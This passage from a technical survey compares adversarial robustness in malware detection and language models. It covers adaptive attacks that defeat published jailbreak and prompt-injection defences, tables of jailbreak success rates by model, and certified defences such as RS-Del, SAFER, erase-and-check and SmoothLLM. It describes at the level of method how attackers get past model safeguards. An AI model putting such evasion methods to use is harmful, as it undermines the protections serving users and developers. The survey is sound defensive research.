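Google deployed a different defence, which scrambles each 16-byte block of a file with one round of the AES cipher and a secret key before passing the file to the network. More rounds would hide the patterns that the network needs to recognise file types. Attackers without the key can train substitute models with their own keys, find changes that fool those models, and hope that the same changes fool Gmail. In a test with 512 substitutes, changing 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time.

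The attack success rate fell from 90% to 20%, but the first figure is for an attacker who had the model's weights and the second is for one who lacked the key. Some of the improvement therefore comes from secrecy alone. When the researchers retrained Magika with a new random seed and kept the weights private, an attack prepared on one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, down from 90% with full access. This protection was weak, because training more substitutes restored most of the attack's success. The secret key protected the model much better, but Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still succeed.

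### Language models under adaptive attack

Three of the Gmail researchers also helped re-test defences for language models that month. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence, with a large compute budget, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

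Three of the defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, had trained models on known kinds of attack. The results fit what Chen and colleagues later found. Meta-SecAlign's approach of training on fixed templates looked secure until they searched for attacks on the trained model. Such training is closer to adversarial retraining than to adversarial training, so the failures don't show that methods that keep updating their attacks would do as badly.

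Nasr and colleagues explicitly set out to learn whether a defence works against a well-resourced attacker, not to measure how hard it is to break. They kept each defence's original test where they could, so the rates aren't strictly comparable across defences.

*SoK*, the comparison published in May 2026, reports that newer models are harder to break with standard attacks. It covers 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful requests. The table shows eight of the models, with each one's average result and the result of the attack that worked best against it.

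| Model | Average attack success rate (%) | Best attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2 | 95.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.8 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| o1-mini | 16.8 | 68.5 |

The last three models do much better on average than the older ones, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B do not. Even the stronger models failed most of the time against the best attack. The newest models in the comparison came out in 2025, so it does not cover the current generation.

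The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to better data curation, alignment in several stages, and red-teaming, in which testers look for failures that developers then fix. To check whether the newer models had simply trained on the test requests, they first fine-tuned two older models on those requests, which reduced the average success rate from 60.0% to 32.1%. The rate was still lower, at 19.8%, for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they conclude that exposure to the test can't explain the whole improvement.

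That seems right, but the fine-tuning closed about 70% of the gap. It closed a similar share on a new set of requests, so the older models had learned more than the test itself. All 13 results for one fine-tuned model on the original requests reappear as the other model's results on the new ones, which appears to be a copying error. The experiment doesn't test the three proposed causes separately, and companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to do so. Red-teaming followed by further training may be a form of adversarial retraining, which would make it hard to separate from the methods in this report.

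The two studies' results are compatible, because a model can be much harder to break with a standard attack and still fail against a determined attacker. *SoK* ran existing attacks with their original settings and at most 20 turns of conversation, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and used far more compute.

### Success rates, budgets and costs

Malware detectors and language models have both looked secure against one attack search and failed against a better one. These failures are real, but an attack's success rate can exaggerate the practical risk if it is reported without how much the attacker could change and how much effort the attack took. Attacks on mixture training succeed 96.62% of the time with unlimited changes but 23.32% of the time with ten, so the first figure alone would hide most of what the training achieved.

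However, the number of changes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues note in the Gmail study that nobody looks at a file's bytes, so changing 1,000 of them need not be more noticeable than changing ten. Once a program makes the changes automatically, the extra work may be negligible. They report byte counts to help compare defences, but acknowledge that the counts don't fully capture the effort involved.

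Time and compute are better measures, though most studies leave them out. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys reviewed in *SoK*, 20 judged attacks by success rate alone. On Llama 3 8B, the most successful attack worked 97.0% of the time and used about 444,000 tokens per request, while another worked 57.5% of the time and used about 900. An attacker who only needs some requests to work would probably choose the second, even though it would rank well below the first by success rate.

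The Gmail researchers argue that a defence can be worthwhile if it makes a component hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as cryptography does, but not if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

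The right standard depends on who is attacking and what they gain. A day of GPU time would deter someone sending ordinary spam but not someone with a valuable target, and a working jailbreak can be copied with almost no effort. Slow attacks can also hinder defenders more than attackers. Bostani and colleagues report that realistic attacks on Android detectors take over 200 seconds per app, which is manageable for an attacker disguising one piece of malware but far too slow for adversarial training. Even with a shortcut that reduced the time to about a second, training took around 15 hours per pass.

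## Which guarantees from malware detection carry over to language?

Some malware detectors make a class of attacks impossible by design, so nobody has to search for the worst input or check whether the search was strong enough.

### Malware detectors that additions can't fool

Monotone detectors, as mentioned earlier, are those whose malicious score *f* never falls when a feature is added. Suppose the attacker can only add features, so every permitted version *x′* keeps all the features of the original program *x*, written *x* ≤ *x′*. If the detector flags any program that scores at least *τ*, then

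$$x'\in S(x)\ \Rightarrow\ x\le x'\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x')$$

$$f(x)\ge\tau\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')\ge f(x)\ge\tau$$

A detector that flags the original program therefore flags every permitted version of it, and the inner maximization takes only one run of the detector, however many versions there are. This guarantee holds no matter how much the attacker knows.

The simplest way to get this property is to forbid negative weights. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained a detector whose features record which six-byte sequences occur in a file, and reset any negative weight to zero after each training step. The detector flags a file when the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold. Sequences typical of benign files end up with a weight of zero, and no added sequence can lower the total. Adding 41 benign-looking sequences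 got every malicious file past the ordinary version, which allows negative weights.

The method also works for spam filters that only record which words an email contains. Appending seven well-chosen words got all the spam in one collection past an ordinary filter, and four words were enough in another. Non-negative weights stopped both attacks.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied the constraint to decision trees in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They first selected the eight of 13 feature categories that an attacker can't easily change in both directions. They dropped IP addresses, for example, because an attacker can move to another server. They reversed the digital signature feature, so that it equals 1 when a trusted company's signature is missing, because an attacker can easily remove such a signature but not obtain one.

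| Data | Measure | Ordinary (%) | Monotone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-byte sequences in Windows programs | Accuracy | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| Words in emails, 2006 collection | Accuracy | 96.5 | 82.6 |
| Words in emails, 2007 collection | Accuracy | 99.7 | 93.6 |
| Scan reports on Windows programs | Malware detected at about 1% false alarms | 74.6 | 61.9 |

Incer and colleagues call the drop of about 13 points in the last row the cost of security. Part of the drop probably comes from discarding features, since the ordinary detector kept them all. The researchers recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either an ordinary or a monotone detector flagged it. One such pair caught about 73% of malware, and adding features to a program could not hide the 56% that the monotone detector caught by itself.

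Accuracy falls because benign features no longer count as evidence. A monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every benign app that has the same features and more. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, report that this problem affects 32% of Android malware when the detector knows a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it can read every feature. Their detector, MalSets, uses a general text-embedding model to turn each feature's name into numbers, then computes

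$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

where *S* is the app's set of features and *φ* is a small neural network. An added feature can raise one of the maxima but can't lower any, so the score is monotone even though *φ* has no constraints on its weights.

MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4 over 30 months of test apps, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the constraint. MalSets scored higher than 10 of the 12 earlier detectors, most of which were not monotone, and far higher than the method from Incer and colleagues, which scored 23.9. None of five attacks evaded MalSets, as its design guarantees. The strongest attack succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the earlier non-monotone detectors.

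### When the guarantee for malware fails

These guarantees assume that the attacker can't remove features. Incer and colleagues consider it possible, but not trivial, for malware to do without an imported function. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that removing one requires the source code, which people who rent ready-made malware may not have. The malware's developers do have it, and Herzog and colleagues describe the removal of malicious features as an open problem. Microsoft notes in a blog post that attackers would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

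Adding content to a file must also never lower a feature's value. This rules out some common features, such as each byte value's share of a file's text, because adding other bytes lowers that share.

Fleshman and colleagues ran into a similar problem with MalConv, which reads raw bytes. MalConv fills the unused part of its input with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as slightly malicious. Appending bytes to a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the file's malware score. Even with non-negative weights, 0.6% of malicious files evaded detection this way, and random bytes worked as well as optimized ones. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites other successful appending attacks on the non-negative network and attributes the weakness to the network's embedding layer. MalSets also uses embeddings but is monotone, because an added feature never replaces or changes an existing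 one.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that any robust detector is monotone once its features take a suitable form. If no permitted change can turn a "malware" verdict into "benign", then permitted changes can only raise the verdict or leave it unchanged. A language filter that resists added words must therefore be monotone in the same sense, meaning that once it flags a message, it must flag every longer message made by adding words.

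### Why added words are different

Suppose a filter has to decide whether a message tells an assistant to send an email. Consider three messages:

- "Send the email."
- "Don't send the email."
- "Don't forget to send the email."

The filter should flag the first and third messages but not the second, although each message only adds words to the previous one. A monotone filter that flags the first message must also flag the second, so it can't classify all three correctly. If MalSets used words as features, "send" would contribute the same amount to the score whether or not "don't" came before it.

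The correct verdict on malware stays the same after edits such as adding an unused import to ransomware. Language is harder because an edit can change the correct verdict, and a guarantee that the model's verdict won't change is then a defect. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about replacing words. If changing one word reverses a sentence's meaning, a certificate covering any one-word change forces a wrong answer on one of the two sentences. Jailbreak suffixes are an exception, since a harmful request followed by gibberish is still harmful.

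The allowed changes are also harder to define for language. The set of vectors that keep every existing 1 can be defined in one line, and so can the set of all 20-token suffixes. But "Send the email" can also be reworded as "Make sure Anna gets this today", which shares no words with it. Nobody can list every such rewording, so there is no precise set for a proof to cover.

A malware detector gives one of two labels, whereas an assistant asked to send an email might send it, ask a question first or send only half of it. This difference also makes guarantees harder to carry over, because a guarantee about the assistant's reply needs a definition of failure that covers every possible reply.

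Non-negative weights are also less useful when there are many possible outputs. A language model converts its scores for thousands of next tokens into probabilities that add up to 1, so an attacker can make a refusal unlikely by raising the scores of other tokens, without lowering the refusal's score. Fleshman and colleagues saw this problem in image classifiers with several classes, where strong attacks defeated their method. Developers can avoid both difficulties by putting a yes/no filter in front of the model and certifying the filter instead.

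Such a filter may also need to prevent only one kind of error, because malware authors want malware to look benign and almost nobody wants benign software to look malicious. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, argue that the same holds for jailbreaks, because users have little reason to make their own harmless requests look harmful. Prompt injection can require preventing both kinds of error, since an attacker might gain either from making an assistant send an email or from stopping it from sending one.

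Language is easier in one respect because the tokens a user supplies are the model's input, so a certificate for token strings applies directly to what an attacker can type. In malware detection, a feature vector may not correspond to any working file, and a certificate for feature vectors protects real files only if it covers every vector that the attacker's changes can produce.

In both fields, attackers can make large changes, since people rarely look at a file's bytes and a jailbreak suffix can be longer than the request. Most of the certificates below cover only a limited number of edits, so large changes can fall outside their guarantees.

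### Random deletion, from bytes to words

RS-Del certifies detectors that read a sequence of bytes. It doesn't need a monotone score, and it allows the attacker to insert, delete or replace any bytes, up to a certain number. It works as follows:

1. Copy the file and delete each byte of the copy with a fixed probability *p*, such as 99.5%.
2. Run a classifier on what remains. The classifier has trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way.
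3. Repeat this on many fresh copies and give the file the most common label.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower bound *μ* on the probability that a random copy gets this label.
5. Convert *μ* into a number of edits that can't change the verdict.

The last step relies on the chance that random deletion removes everything the attacker changed. Suppose the attacker replaces *r* bytes. With probability *pʳ*, all *r* positions disappear, and the original and altered files leave identical copies, which must get the same label. The probability of that label on the altered file is therefore at least *μ* − (1 − *pʳ*). The same bound holds for insertions and deletions. If there are two labels, the verdict is safe as long as the bound is at least one half, so the certified number of edits is

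$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\left(\tfrac32-\mu\right)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

For example, deleting 90% of the bytes certifies robustness to five edits when *μ* = 0.95. The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level because *μ* is estimated from a sample of copies.

Since *μ* can't exceed 1, the deletion rate limits how many edits the method can certify. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv on Windows programs, and the table compares their results with this limit.

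| Bytes deleted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Median certified edits | Limit set by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9 | – | – |
| 90 | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 99 | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5 | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9 | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

The medians are almost at the limit, so a better classifier would hardly improve them. Certifying more edits requires deleting more bytes, which eventually lowers accuracy. On a second collection of programs, certifying a median of 68 edits already lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

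A defender who cares mainly about missed malware can raise the limit by lowering the detection threshold. If the detector flags a file when as few as 5% of its copies look malicious, the limit for malware at 99.5% deletion rises from 138 edits to 597. By adjusting the threshold, Huang and colleagues certified a median of up to 582 edits for malicious files with no loss of accuracy.

These numbers are small for a program file. The median of 137 edits is about 0.06% of the file, while Lucas and colleagues tested attacks that made files up to 5% larger. Small edits can still matter. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of detection rules, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so changing those bytes could evade most of the rules. RS-Del classified 91% of test files correctly with a certificate for 128 edits. It also lowered the code displacement attack's success rate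 by 20 percentage points in tests, but it doesn't guarantee that reduction.

A year later, the same team applied the method to text in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant et al., 2024). They deleted words instead of bytes and extended the proof to more than two labels by comparing the most common label with the second most common. They tested the method with RoBERTa, a language model they trained as a classifier.

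| Text | Average length (words) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy with deletion (%) | Median certified edits (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

Accuracy fell most on film reviews, possibly because a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is positive. At 90% deletion, the median number of certified edits for reviews was only two, out of a possible six. The classifier's uncertainty therefore limited certification more than the deletion rate did, unlike in the malware tests.

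Random deletion suits program files better than prompts because files are much longer. A 250,000-byte file still has about 1,250 bytes left after 99.5% of them are deleted. A typical jailbreak suffix is 20 tokens long, and certifying that many edits by majority vote requires deleting at least 96.6% of the tokens. A 30-token request with a 20-token suffix would then have fewer than two tokens left on average, which is rarely enough to tell what the user wants.

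### Certificates for synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets the attacker replace every word in a text, but only with synonyms from a fixed table. This largely avoids two of the problems with language, because the table defines the allowed changes and synonyms usually don't change the correct answer.

Their method makes many versions of the text, replacing each word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, and takes the most common label. Two synonyms have mostly the same related words, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the versions that the classifier sees. Let *qᵢ* be the smallest fraction of related words that word *i* shares with any of its synonyms. Then synonym swaps can change the probability of any label by at most

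$$1-\prod_i q_i$$

The verdict is certified if the winning label leads by more than twice this bound. For example, in a ten-word sentence where every *qᵢ* is 0.98, the bound is about 0.18, so the winning label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points.

With the language model BERT, the method certified correct answers for 87.35% of film reviews. An ordinary BERT model classified 91% of clean reviews correctly but only 20.1% under one synonym attack. The results depend heavily on the task. A smaller network had a certified accuracy of 81.16% on film reviews but only 24.92% on Amazon reviews. The certificate doesn't cover misspellings, extra words, synonyms missing from the table, or any jailbreak suffix.

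### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues designed their certificate for harmful prompts with added tokens. A filter *h* returns 1 if a prompt looks harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If *P* is a harmful request and *α* is a suffix of at most *d* tokens, then

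$$\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\ \ge\ h(P)$$

because erasing exactly the suffix leaves *P*, which the filter then checks. The proof works for any suffix within the length limit, whatever search produced it. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. This was 92% when Llama 2 acted as the filter and 100% on 120 test prompts for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task. Without erasing, a greedy coordinate gradient attack with 12 added tokens was enough to reduce the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

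Erase-and-check makes the filter behave much like a monotone detector, since adding a few tokens can't hide a request that the filter would flag without them. It also shares a monotone detector's weakness, because a version that erases words anywhere in the message can turn "Don't send the email" into "send the email" and flag a message that means the opposite. In tests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method correctly passed 97% to 98% of harmless prompts. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and real users' messages may more often contain a harmful-looking phrase in a harmless context.

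Checking a prompt takes much longer when the attacker can add tokens in more places. For a suffix, the number of versions to check grows in proportion to *d*. A block of added tokens could start anywhere, so the number also grows with the length of the prompt. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the method has to try every combination of positions, which means about 60,000 versions for a 20-token prompt with up to six tokens erased.

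| Scattered tokens covered | Average time per prompt (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4.59 |
| 6 | 28.11 |

Checking a random 30% of the versions with a suffix erased still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds, but without a guarantee.

The certificate doesn't cover rewording, because erasing tokens can't restore words that the attacker has replaced. It also doesn't help with a harmful request that the filter misses in its original form. The DistilBERT filter's training and test requests came from the same collection, so its certified rate could be lower on other kinds of harmful requests.

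### Certificates for chatbots in 2025 and 2026

SmoothLLM applies random changes to a chatbot's input. It changes some of the characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and combines the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If each copy has a probability *α* of defeating the jailbreak, the probability that at least half of *N* copies do so is

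$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With 11 copies and *α* = 0.8, this is about 98.8%. But *α* depends on the assumption that the attack's suffix stops working once at least *k* characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates for GCG and PAIR fall gradually as more characters change instead of dropping to zero. It proposes a weaker assumption that allows a small probability of success after *k* changes, and uses measured success rates to calculate the guarantee.

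This is more realistic, but the guarantee now depends on how known attacks behave. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for a suffix that still works after random changes. RS-Del and erase-and-check don't have this weakness, because their proofs make no assumption about how the attacker chose the edits.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies Llama 3 against a limited number of changed tokens. The method keeps the fixed structure of the prompt, randomly removes tokens from the rest, and fine-tunes the model to cope with the gaps. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. Fine-tuning seems to solve much of the practical problem of answering incomplete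 prompts. However, the 1.2% is a measured success rate and doesn't show how many changed tokens the certificate covers.

The arithmetic of random removal also applies to language. If a method keeps ten of 100 tokens at random, it has about a 52% chance of removing all the changed tokens when there are six, but only 47% when there are seven. A majority vote can therefore certify at most six changes, even if the model handles every incomplete prompt perfectly. To certify 20 changes, the method could keep at most three of the 100 tokens.

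*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents another smoothing defence. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it works with any language model, including closed ones, which is a practical advantage over methods that require fine-tuning. The paper reports good results against both established and adaptive attacks, but its method doesn't make it easier to define what counts as a rewording.
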